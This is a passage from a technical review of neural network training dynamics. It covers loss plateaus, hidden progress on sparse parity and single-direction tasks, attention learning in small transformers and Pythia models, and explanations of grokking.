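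The formula implies that scarce data tends to shorten the plateau in the training loss. For α = 0.01, the leading term gives a time of 9.2 for a relevant coordinate without a chance correlation. If a chance correlation adds 0.45 to the coordinate's growth rate, the time falls to 6.4. An early drop in the training loss can therefore mean that the network is fitting chance correlations in the sample.

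A large α reverses the order of events. The network first trains lazily and fits the data in a time of order 1/α². If there are fewer examples than dimensions, it fits them with many small weights and predicts new data poorly. With a penalty λ > 0, the term α⁴e^(−2λt) shrinks until the kernel begins to depend on w, at about t = 2 ln(α)/λ. The network then moves to a solution with few nonzero weights, which it would not do without the penalty. If the target is sparse, the test error falls. For α = 10 and λ = 0.01, fitting takes a time of about 0.01, but the test error falls only near t = 460. The training error ends slightly higher than before the change because the penalty prevents an exact fit.

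Nishiyama and Imaizumi found that, for λ = 0 and fewer examples than dimensions, smaller initial weights (a smaller α) lead to a sparser solution but also slow the final approach to it after the plateau. Their simulations with 500 dimensions agreed closely with the theory. On gene expression data with 100 samples and 200 features, the theory predicted the final test errors well but matched only the trend in the convergence speeds. Nishiyama and Imaizumi proved the DMFT equations for a slightly modified network over any fixed training time, but their calculation of the separate phases is heuristic.

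### Feature learning and unlearning

Diagonal networks can only select input coordinates. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied a network whose hidden units can turn in any direction:

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)

Here σ is the activation function, and the m input weight vectors wᵢ have length one. The labels depend on a single input direction, plus noise. Montanari and Urbani let n and d grow at a fixed ratio and then let m grow while n/(md), the number of examples per parameter, stays fixed. When the output weights aᵢ start at a size that doesn't depend on m, training passes through the stages in the table.

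| Time | Weights | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Hidden units turn toward the relevant direction | Falls | Falls equally |
| Between 1 and m | Output weights grow | Falls slowly | Roughly constant |
| Order m and beyond | Output weights reach order √m and hidden units turn away | Falls to zero | Rises |

If the target has the same form as a hidden unit, the training and test errors first approach the level of the label noise, which is the lowest test error any predictor can reach. The training loss then almost levels off. When it falls again, the network is memorising the noise, and each hidden unit's overlap with the relevant direction shrinks to order 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. Here the features get worse while the loss drops, whereas in silent alignment they improve before it drops.

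Overfitting is delayed because the output weights grow slowly. A theorem by Peter Bartlett limits how well such a network can fit noise, given the average size of its output weights. With a fixed number of examples per parameter, this average must reach order √m before the network can fit the noise exactly. Once the network has learned the relevant direction, the output weights grow at a rate of order 1/m, so they take a time of order m to change noticeably. Larger networks therefore start to overfit later if the dataset grows with them.

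When the labels are pure noise, the network learns to output roughly zero in a time of order 1. In a time of order √m, where m is the number of hidden units, the hidden units' weight vectors move substantially, although the training error stays flat to leading order. The training error falls to zero only at times of order m. For 10,000 hidden units, these times are of order 1, 100 and 10,000. The labels contain no structure, so a large change in the weights during a plateau doesn't show that a network is finding any.

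Starting the output weights at order √m can produce the opposite mismatch between training loss and features. The network quickly learns the best linear approximation to the target. The hidden units then move substantially, but at right angles to the relevant direction, which lowers the training error while the test error stays constant.

These results rest on an approximation in which Montanari and Urbani replaced the network's error on each example with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. Simulations of real two-layer networks matched the predictions well, including the late rise in test error. The proofs for the original network cover only early training. One shows that the gap between test and training error stays small up to times well below m^(1/4), which is consistent with late overfitting but doesn't establish unlearning at times of order m. The task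 is also favourable, because the target has a linear component that the hidden units can detect immediately.

### Networks about as wide as their inputs

When a target depends on one direction, the hidden units need not differ much from one another. Zhou and colleagues studied a teacher and a student that each have k hidden units, with k growing in proportion to the input dimension d. As in Saad and Solla's committee machines, the output weights are fixed and every training step uses a fresh example.

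The number of overlaps between student and teacher units now grows without limit. Zhou and colleagues therefore track averages of their powers:

Qₚ = (1/k) Σᵢⱼ (Ωᵢⱼ)ᵖ

Here Ωᵢⱼ is the overlap between student unit i and teacher unit j, and similar averages describe the overlaps within each network. Each power of the overlap corresponds to one part of the teacher's function. Q₁ measures how well the student has learned the linear part, Q₂ the quadratic part, and higher powers the rest. At learning rate η, the student learns the linear part in about d/η steps and the quadratic part in about d²/η. During this time the distribution of overlaps stays close to Gaussian, so equations for Q₁ and Q₂ alone predict the loss.

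A plateau follows. For ReLU units, the theory's loss formula puts it at about 3% of the initial loss. The student's weights W and the teacher's weights W⁰ now satisfy

Σᵢ wᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢ⁰ and WᵀW = W⁰ᵀW⁰

The condition on WᵀW still allows the student's units to be a rotated mixture of the teacher's units, so each student unit can have only a slight overlap with every teacher unit. Saad and Solla's plateau has a narrower symmetry, under permutations of the units, and ends when that symmetry breaks. In the wider networks the units already differ, but rotating them leaves the linear and quadratic parts of the function unchanged.

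This affects how to measure the representation. Since WᵀW = W⁰ᵀW⁰, the summed inputs to the hidden units for any two examples are equally similar in the student and teacher networks. Centred kernel alignment is unchanged by rotations, so it would give these inputs a perfect score before any student unit matched its teacher unit.

The plateau ends with specialization, when many student units each align strongly with a teacher unit. Let r be the lowest degree above two that appears in the activation function's expansion in Hermite polynomials. It is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. Once the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts, an overlap ω grows as

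dω/dt ∝ η ω^(r−1)/(kd)

Each student unit's largest overlap starts at about √(log k/k), because it is the largest of k small random values. Solving the equation from there gives a specialization time proportional to

k^(1+r/2) / (η (log k)^((r−2)/2))

These overlaps grow proportionally more slowly when they are small, as the weights of deeper linear networks do, unlike the asymmetry in Saad and Solla's networks. For ReLU units, solving the equation shows that the largest overlaps have grown by only 41% halfway through the plateau and reach ten times their initial size only after 99% of it. Someone measuring individual units in the middle of the plateau would therefore see little sign of the coming drop in loss.

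Zhou and colleagues tested the formula on networks with up to 560 units and 560 inputs. At η = 0.1, the measured onset of specialization followed the predicted scaling for r from 3 to 6. They attribute this good agreement, despite the noise of single-example training, to the conditions on W. The network's fast corrections back toward those conditions cancel much of the noise that would otherwise build up in the overlaps, an effect they call quadratic shielding. Their calculation assumes that the weights always satisfy the conditions exactly, which training doesn't enforce at every step.

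Specialization doesn't guarantee a perfect solution. A ReLU student unit can align with a teacher unit or point the opposite way, because both directions reduce the leading nonlinear part of the loss equally. If the output weights are fixed, units pointing the opposite way can keep the student from matching the teacher.

In the extensive-width theory, the plateau ends through a process that depends explicitly on width and on the network finding many separate features. The infinite-width theory has no counterpart to this process. Zhou and colleagues estimate when this specialization transition begins, but they have no small set of equations for the whole transition.

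### What each limit holds fixed

| Theory | Held fixed | Sent to infinity | Predicted timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saad and Solla | Number of hidden units | Input dimension | Plateau of order ln(1/initial asymmetry), in examples per dimension |
| Bordelon and Pehlevan | Dataset, training time, γ₀ | Width | Plateau of order ln γ₀ in the whitened linear example, in feature-learning time |
| Nishiyama and Imaizumi | n/d, α | n and d | Plateau of order ln(1/α) |
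| Montanari and Urbani | n/d, then n/(md) | n and d, then m | Feature learning at order 1, overfitting at order m |
| Zhou and colleagues | k/d | k and d | Specialization after about k^(1+r/2)/η steps, up to logarithms |

The theories differ most visibly in their predictions for wider networks. In the infinite-width theory, widening an already very wide network at the same γ₀ leaves the plateau unchanged. In Montanari and Urbani's theory, doubling both the width and the number of examples roughly doubles the time before overfitting. In Zhou and colleagues' theory, increasing both the number of ReLU units and the number of inputs from 500 to 1,000 at the same learning rate makes specialization take about seven times as many examples. These predictions don't contradict one another, because each theory changes different quantities along with the width. But a real network's size alone doesn't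 determine which limit describes it best.

Training time is a further constraint. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) derives mean field equations for networks with several layers. The order parameters become deterministic as the system grows, with depth and training time held fixed. Like the infinite-width theory, these equations may therefore not cover the end of a plateau that lengthens with network size.

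## Hidden progress or random search: parities and transformers

When a loss stays flat for thousands of steps and then suddenly drops, the optimizer may have searched at random until it found a solution, or it may have moved steadily toward one while the loss hardly changed. In most of the models described so far, some quantity grew throughout the plateau. But theorists chose those models because they could solve them mathematically, and in many of them a partly correct direction already lowers the loss a little. A harder test is a task in which a partly correct solution does not lower the loss at all.

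The two explanations predict different distributions of time spent on the plateau. A memoryless search has the same small chance of success at every step, so a run that has spent a long time on the plateau is no closer to the end than a new one. About 10% of runs would finish within the first tenth of the average waiting time. If hidden progress ends the plateau, such early finishes should be rare.

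A simpler cause of some sudden jumps is a score that counts an answer as right only above some threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that such a score can jump while the underlying quantity improves smoothly, and it mentions smoother progress measures for networks that learn modular addition. A threshold can explain a jump in accuracy but not a flat training loss, because the loss has no threshold.

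### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity task, the input is a list of n random bits, each −1 or 1 with equal probability. The label is the product of the k bits in a hidden set S:

y = Πᵢ xᵢ, with i running over S

With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets, and the number grows roughly as nᵏ. If a learner has found two of the three relevant bits, their product still agrees with the label only half the time, because the third bit is random. Every wrong set has exactly zero correlation with the label, so testing the sets one by one gives no hint of the right one until it is reached.

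The difficulty is in the computation rather than the amount of data. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 20 examples are usually enough to identify S when n = 50 and k = 3. Gaussian elimination can find S quickly because the labels are linear equations modulo 2, but it fails if a small fraction of the labels are wrong. Methods that use only noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent usually does, provably need time that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k.

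Barak, Edelman, Goel and colleagues found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that ordinary training solves small versions of this task. They tested transformers, single neurons with oscillating activations, and two-layer networks of very different widths with ReLU and polynomial activations. The loss stayed at chance level for a long time and then dropped abruptly. The number of steps before the drop scaled as n^O(k), close to the theoretical minimum for methods of this kind.

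Trying sets of k bits at random would also take about nᵏ attempts, so the scaling alone doesn't show whether the networks searched at random. But a neural network would have to search over weights, and doing that at random would take far longer than the networks took. Random weights are close to a solution only with a probability that shrinks exponentially in n, and nothing in the usual initialization favours functions of only a few bits.

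The timing didn't fit a memoryless search either. Across many random seeds, Barak and colleagues saw no runs that finished very early by luck. When they repeated training from the same initial weights with different random examples, the loss curves were similar, and most of the variation in training time came from the initial weights. If the random examples were driving a search, runs with the same initial weights should have finished at very different times.

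### The Fourier gap

The hidden progress comes from the gradient. Take a single ReLU neuron f(x) = max(0, w·x) and the loss 1 − y f(x), which equals the common hinge loss while the output is below one in size. Averaged over the data, gradient descent pushes weight i by

gᵢ = E[y xᵢ 1(w·x > 0)]

where 1(w·x > 0) is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Because xᵢ² = 1, multiplying the label by xᵢ removes bit i from the product if i is in S and adds it if i is not. For a relevant bit, gᵢ is therefore the correlation between the neuron's activity and a product of k − 1 bits. For an irrelevant bit, the product has k + 1 bits.

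If all the weights are equal and positive, the neuron is active when most of the bits are 1. This majority function correlates slightly with products of a few bits, and the correlation shrinks as more bits are included in the product, as long as their number is small compared with n. The relevant weights therefore get larger gradient updates than the rest. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, because a function's correlations with every product of bits are its Fourier coefficients.

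For 101 bits and k = 2, the push is 0.0398 on each of the two relevant weights and −0.0004 on each of the others. For k = 4, the pushes on the relevant weights are only 0.0004 in size, but that is 32 times the size of the pushes on the other weights. For odd k, all the pushes on this neuron are zero unless it has a bias term.

### How a small advantage adds up

These pushes are averages. The push from a single example is −1, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so for k = 2 the noise in one step is 18 times as large as the signal. But the signal always points in the same direction, so its total grows in proportion to the number of examples t, while the total noise grows only as √t. The table gives both totals in multiples of the learning rate, assuming that the weights change too little to affect which inputs activate the neuron.

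| Examples seen | Signal in each relevant weight | Typical noise in every weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 398 | 71 |
| 100,000 | 3,980 | 224 |

After 100 examples, the relevant weights are indistinguishable from the irrelevant ones. After 10,000, the relevant weights have typically changed about twice as much as the most-changed of the 99 irrelevant weights. If all the weights started at 0.01 and the learning rate is 10⁻⁷, each relevant weight has by then grown by only 0.4%, and the loss has fallen by about three parts in a million.

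The same calculation explains why training takes so long at larger k. The relevant push shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples required for the signal to match the noise grows roughly as n^(k−1). With 101 bits, it is about 316 for k = 2 and about 3.1 million for k = 4.

To detect this progress in real networks, Barak and colleagues measured the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It rose gradually during the plateau, and computing it doesn't require knowing S. But a rise alone doesn't rule out a random search, because noise by itself makes the largest change grow as √t. Growth faster than √t would be stronger evidence of progress, as would finding the largest changes at the relevant bits. The total distance the weights have moved is a worse measure. In the example, noise still accounts for about 60% of the squared distance after 10,000 examples.

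The theory covers less than the experiments. The theorem for two-layer ReLU networks relies on very large batches, which average away most of the noise, so it doesn't directly apply to training with small batches. Barak and colleagues could analyze the whole training run in a more artificial network, which multiplies k linear functions, each applied to a separate block of the input that contains one relevant bit. On average, the label contributes to the updates of only the k relevant weights, and its contribution to each is the product of the other k − 1. If all k weights equal w, this gives dw/dt = w^(k−1), the same equation as for a chain of k linear layers.

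### The information exponent

A version of the same equation describes a much wider class of tasks and shows how much noise may obscure the early signal. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) studied teachers that depend on one direction v of an N-dimensional Gaussian input x. The label is g(v·x) plus noise, and the student is g(w·x), where v and w are unit vectors. Each step uses a fresh example. The only order parameter is the overlap m = w·v.

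The function g is a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another for Gaussian inputs. Up to constants, the first few are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. If uⱼ is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree j, normalized to variance one, the average loss is

2 Σⱼ uⱼ² (1 − mʲ) + constant

A random starting vector has an overlap m of about 1/√N. When m is this small, the term of lowest degree k ≥ 1 with a nonzero coefficient dominates, and k is called the information exponent. Early in training, the average gain in m per example is proportional to m^(k−1).

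A small change in the target can change the exponent. The function z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, so it has a component of degree one and an exponent of 1. Subtracting 3z removes that component and raises the exponent to 3. The middle column of the table gives the number of examples the student needs, up to a logarithmic factor for k = 2 and logarithmic factors for k = 3. The last column compares the noise in the first step with the average gain for N = 3,000, ignoring constants.

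| Function g | Exponent k | Examples needed | Noise relative to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | N | 1 |
| z² | 2 | N log N | 55 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | N² | 3,000 |

For larger k, the number of examples is about N^(k−1), the same power of the dimension as in the parity example and for the same reason.

Ben Arous and colleagues divide training into a search phase, in which the overlap is close to zero, and a descent phase. The descent takes about N examples whatever the exponent, so for k ≥ 2 the search uses nearly all the data when N is large. In simulations with N = 3,000 and z³ − 3z, they allowed 90 million examples for runs from random starting points and 1.5 million for runs that started from an overlap of 0.5, which quickly found the teacher.

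This is the best theoretical support for the search view. The initial overlap is no larger than would be expected between two random vectors, and in the hard cases the noise in a single step is far larger than the average gain. Runs with different random examples also took visibly different paths through the search phase, but runs that started from an overlap of 0.5 stayed close together.

But when training succeeds in high dimensions, it succeeds because of the drift, even if the drift is invisible in any single step. The chance that a random vector has a substantial overlap with v is exponentially small in N, so random guessing would not find one in a reasonable time. Ben Arous and colleagues describe a case with no signal, in which a linear student is trained on z² − 1. The average loss is then the same for every w, and the student wanders around the sphere without ever gaining a substantial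 overlap.

The drift may still be hard to detect in the middle of a plateau. Without noise, an overlap with exponent 3 grows like the weight in a chain of three linear layers. For N = 3,000, the overlap would rise only from 0.018 to 0.037 by halfway through the search, and the accumulated noise can be about as large as the starting value. This analysis covers a single direction, whereas Kumar considers the recovery of several during one plateau.

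The waiting time depends on how the network is trained as well as on the target. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) studies parities whose inputs come from a random walk, so that successive examples are similar. If exactly one bit flips between two examples, the label flips only if the parity includes that bit. With a suitable training algorithm, a two-layer ReLU network can learn a parity of any fixed size from such data in a number of steps proportional to the number of input bits. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with a loss that treats each example separately, can take longer for parities of more than six bits.

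### Attention in small transformers

Parities and single-direction teachers are very different from the sequences that language models learn from. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for hidden progress in transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words, symbols or numbers. Its attention layers compute scores that determine how much information each position takes from every earlier one. The table of these scores is called the attention map.

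In the main task, the network reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and must output 16 more. The first output is a copy of the first input, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17. Every training step used 256 new sequences, so the network couldn't memorise a fixed dataset. It had one layer and one attention head, and it left out the usual softmax function. Other researchers had suspected that softmax caused plateaus by making gradients vanish, but the plateau appeared without it and lasted longer in a version with it.

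During the plateau, the network already had a partial solution, since it copied the first number correctly. A similar network first learned the final carry in multi-digit addition, and when the task was to rearrange a sequence, it first produced the right numbers in the wrong order. These plateaus therefore lie between drops in the loss.

The rest of the output was repetitive. Within about 50 steps, around 80% of the outputs were the same as the next one, compared with about 6% in the correct answers. Meanwhile, the hidden states at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, so the representation at first became less useful for telling positions apart. Repetition in the training data doesn't explain this, because in a task where neighbouring correct outputs are never equal, the network still used only a few different tokens and the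 similarity reached 0.8. But repetitive sequences do seem easy to learn. When the correct answer was to repeat the first input 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

The attention map improved before the loss did. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of absolute attention scores that fell on the input positions needed for each output. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss hardly fell. Repetition and the similarity between hidden states both declined over the same steps.

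So far this evidence concerns only timing. To test whether attention determines the length of the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention scores at the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and the similarity of the hidden states peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged both the plateau and the repetition.

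In another experiment, they gave a new network the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token and its position) and the attention weights of a fully trained network, and trained only the later layers. The plateau disappeared. When they gave the new network only the trained embeddings, or only the trained weights of the layers after attention, the plateau remained. This shows that learning where to attend is the bottleneck in this task.

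The interventions are causal evidence about what makes the plateau long. They don't show why attention improves so slowly, which Gopalani and Hu leave open. The attention measure also requires knowing the correct positions, so it can't predict a loss drop in a task whose solution is unknown.

### Steps that look random

A flat stretch of training loss can contain both progress and apparently random motion. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained a four-layer transformer with about 600,000 weights to map each string to one of K possible answers. A second short string, the selector, determines which one is correct. A network that ignores the selector can only spread its guesses evenly, which gives a loss of ln K, or about 3.0 for 20 answers. The loss quickly fell to this value and stayed there for up to thousands of steps.

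Successive changes in the weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.04 on the plateau and about 0.8 during the drop. Sahasrabudhe describes the movement on the plateau as a random walk, but two random directions in a space with 600,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.001. If 100 changes of equal length all had a similarity of 0.04 with one another, their shared direction would account for about 80% of the squared distance travelled. Sahasrabudhe measured only successive changes, so a persistent drift is possible but not established. The optimizer's momentum could also make successive changes slightly similar.

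Noise didn't help the network escape the plateau. Raising the learning rate about sevenfold, which makes the steps both larger and noisier, lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. Smaller batches also increased the number of examples needed, by up to 1.8 times. If noise drove the search, one would expect more of it to shorten the wait.

The network began to depend on the selector about halfway through the wait. Sahasrabudhe detected this by shuffling the selectors among the examples and checking whether the loss rose. Part of the gap between this point and the end of the wait comes from the definitions, because a loss increase of 0.1 counted as dependence, while the wait ended only when the loss had halved. Most of the results come from a single random seed per setting, and waiting times varied greatly in the few settings with several seeds.

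### Early training of language models

Gopalani and Hu checked whether hidden states also collapse in real language models. They took checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and had each one generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. At initialization, the average similarity between the hidden states in the last layer was 0.4 to 0.65. Within a few training steps it rose above 0.9, and many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, which has 7 billion parameters, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and fell to 0.43 by step 600.

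This check is observational, since Gopalani and Hu didn't intervene on the training of the large models. They found that these models pass through a similar collapse, but they couldn't measure attention progress in them because ordinary text has no single correct attention map.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied and intervened on Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random seeds. They tested when each model could first complete a simple pattern, such as repeating an earlier string. The timing varied widely between models of the same size trained from different seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all those with 160 million or more parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

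The probability of the correct token jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the later checkpoint's attention maps into the earlier one, leaving everything else unchanged. Replacing the maps of the 16 most influential heads was enough to recover most of the missing performance. The rest of the earlier model could therefore use the right attention patterns before the model produced them itself. This is causal evidence about the trained model, comparable to a readout refit, though the researchers chose the heads for their benefit on the prompt being tested.

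The random timing is consistent with both random search and hidden progress. In the parity experiments, training time also varied between seeds, and most of the variation came from the initial weights. Separating the two explanations in language models would require repeating training from the same initial weights with the data in a different order. Most of these checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a change that looks abrupt may have built up over hundreds of steps.

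Baherwani and colleagues could look more closely in a synthetic task based on parities. A one-layer transformer read 16 random bits and had to output 16 new ones, each the parity of three of the inputs. The loss fell in steps. At each drop the network learned one of the output bits, in an order that varied between seeds. In the drop they examined most closely, two attention heads changed together from nearly uniform attention to attending to the correct three bits. When the researchers biased every head's attention scores toward the correct bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Computing a parity of three known bits is easy for such a network, so it had spent nearly all of the waiting time finding which bits to use.

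## Change that continues after the training data are fitted

Many of the parity and attention experiments used fresh examples at every step, so the loss could fall only if the network learned something about the task. A network trained repeatedly on the same examples can also bring its loss close to zero by memorising them, and its features can keep changing afterwards.

This is possible because fitting the data leaves most of the weights undetermined. If a network has D weights and fits n numerical labels exactly, its weights satisfy n equations. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) note in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* that the solutions form a smooth surface with D − n dimensions whenever the kernel matrix on the training set is invertible. With 100,000 weights and 1,000 labels, the surface has 99,000 dimensions. The equations constrain predictions only on the training inputs, so moving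 along the surface can greatly change predictions on new data.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found an extreme case in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers to fill in tables of binary operations, such as division modulo 97. Each number was an abstract symbol, so the network had to learn all arithmetic relations from the table. When it trained on half of the table, its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there became nearly perfect only after close to a million. After the network had fitted the training half, its loss on the other half rose for a long time before it fell.

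Power and colleagues called this late generalization grokking. The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25–30% of the table of combinations, each percentage point removed increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed.

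These networks are classifiers, and their cross-entropy loss depends on how confident their answers are as well as whether they are correct. The loss can therefore be well above zero even when every training answer is correct. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, observed grokking while the loss stayed nearly flat and well above zero.

### How a transformer adds modulo 113

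*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) investigates the delay by reverse-engineering a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. The network was trained with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted these pairs within about 1,400 epochs but generalized to the others only after around 10,000.

The trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle. For a whole-number frequency k, let ω = 2πk/113. The computation then has three steps:

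1. The embedding turns a and b into the sines and cosines of ωa and ωb.
2. The middle layers combine these into cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)), using identities such as cos(ω(a + b)) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb.
3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(ω(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14 go 112/113 of the way around the circle. The network added the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

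A weighted sum of these five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. The loss rose significantly when Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five frequencies from the output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five. Networks trained from four other random seeds used the same algorithm with different frequencies.

The researchers then used these key frequencies to compute two losses at earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies contribute to the output. It is low if the algorithm alone gives the right answers. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network answers from memory and rises as its answers on those pairs come to depend on the algorithm.

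| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The training and test losses both stayed flat for the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, while the network was replacing memorised answers with computed ones. The network had learned the algorithm well before the test loss fell, but leftovers of the memorised solution still disturbed its output on new pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute the final drop in test loss to weight decay, which removed these leftovers.

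Their measurements also count against an earlier suggestion that grokking is a random walk along the set of solutions, which ends when the network happens to reach one that generalizes. Such a walk would be unlikely to move the two measures steadily in the direction of the algorithm.

### What an observer has to know beforehand

To compute the restricted or excluded loss, one has to know that the solution consists of waves and which frequencies it uses. Nanda and colleagues took the frequencies from the fully trained network. They also removed each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and took the largest resulting loss, which gave broadly similar curves. This variant works during training, but one still has to know that the algorithm is periodic.

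Two other measures require less prior knowledge but are less informative. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the weights' strength is spread over the frequencies, and it can be computed without knowing which frequencies the network uses. However, it rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already falling. The sum of squared weights requires no knowledge of the task. It fell smoothly during circuit formation, but a decrease in the size of the weights doesn't show what a network is learning.

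According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Such measures can explain a transition after the fact, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when one would happen.

### From lazy to rich training

An explanation based on waves applies only to tasks like modular arithmetic. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Tanishq Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more general explanation, in which the network first fits the data with nearly fixed features and later learns features that generalize.

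Their main example uses ordinary gradient descent on a fixed dataset, without weight decay:

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + ½εh², and y = ½(β·x)²

The inputs have D independent Gaussian components, each with variance 1/D, and training changes only the N weight vectors wᵢ. The target y is purely quadratic, but the hidden units have both a linear and a quadratic part. The constant ε sets the strength of the quadratic part. The constant α scales the output, and a larger α makes training lazier, as Chizat and colleagues had shown for other networks.

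Write w̄ for the average weight vector and M for the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ. The output is then

f(x) = αw̄·x + ½αε xᵀMx

In a wide network, w̄ starts near zero and M near the identity matrix, so the features favour no direction. A perfect solution has w̄ = 0 and αεM = ββᵀ.

The initial kernel has a much larger eigenvalue for linear functions (1/D) than for most quadratic functions (2ε²/D²), so the network initially learns linear patterns D/(2ε²) times as fast as most quadratic ones. With 100 inputs (D = 100), that is 50 times as fast for ε = 1 and 5,000 times as fast for ε = 0.1. No linear function can predict this target on new inputs, but one can fit much of a small training set by chance. The training loss therefore falls early while the test error rises.

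The average squared error on new data has three parts:

¼(‖β‖²/D − αε tr M/D)² + ‖αεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) + α²‖w̄‖²/D

Here tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries. The middle part measures how far the features are from the target's direction, and the last part comes from the useless linear function. In the experiment, the linear part grew first. The features began to align after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, and the test error then fell.

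Grokking of this kind requires an intermediate amount of data. Learning a quadratic function takes on the order of D² examples with fixed features and on the order of D with learned features. In one comparison, a network trained on 50 examples never generalized, one trained on 120 grokked, and one trained on 500 had training and test errors that fell together.

If laziness causes the delay, reducing α should shorten it even when the initial weights stay the same size. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this in the polynomial task and the kind of transformer Nanda and colleagues had studied. The result also held for a handwritten-digit network in which other researchers had produced grokking by enlarging the initial weights. *Position* (2025) likewise treats grokking as the result of a poor initialization, and lists larger targets and smaller initial weights among the ways to avoid it.

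The other prediction concerns the initial kernel's alignment with the task. Kumar and colleagues replaced the labels with individual eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix. The network generalized immediately with the top eigenvector as labels, grokked with the 70th, and never generalized with the 100th. In the polynomial task, worse initial alignment (a smaller ε) lengthened the delay but lowered the final test error. The poorly aligned network had to learn better features because its initial ones were of little use.

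The lazy-to-rich account fits the transformer less well. The transformer's loss soon departed from that of its linear approximation, so its early training was not strictly lazy, yet it still grokked. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed feature learning.

### Weight decay and competing circuits

Earlier explanations focused on the size of the weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) compared how training and test loss depend on the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the norm is large enough, but test loss is low only in an intermediate range. A network with large initial weights can therefore fit the data quickly but generalize only after weight decay shrinks its weights. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules,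 and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition between a circuit that memorises the answers and one that computes them. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows because it stores more examples. Above a critical dataset size, the computing circuit can fit the data with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

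This account predicts that a network will return to memorizing if it continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues observed this "ungrokking" on many tasks, and test accuracy often fell to nearly zero. They also found that some networks trained on datasets near the critical size generalized only partly, with a test accuracy of about 70% in one case.

Grokking can happen without weight decay, which is the clearest evidence against weight decay as a general cause. In the polynomial task, and in a two-layer network that Kumar and colleagues trained on modular addition, the weights grew while the network grokked. The million-step run by Power and colleagues had no weight decay either. But weight decay does matter in some networks. When Nanda and colleagues removed it from their transformer, the network didn't grok and the excluded loss didn't rise.

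Ungrokking is harder to explain as a shift from lazy to rich training, because the network loses useful features it had already learned. The circuit account explains ungrokking directly. That account concerns cross-entropy training with weight decay, so counterexamples with squared error and no weight decay limit its scope but don't refute it.

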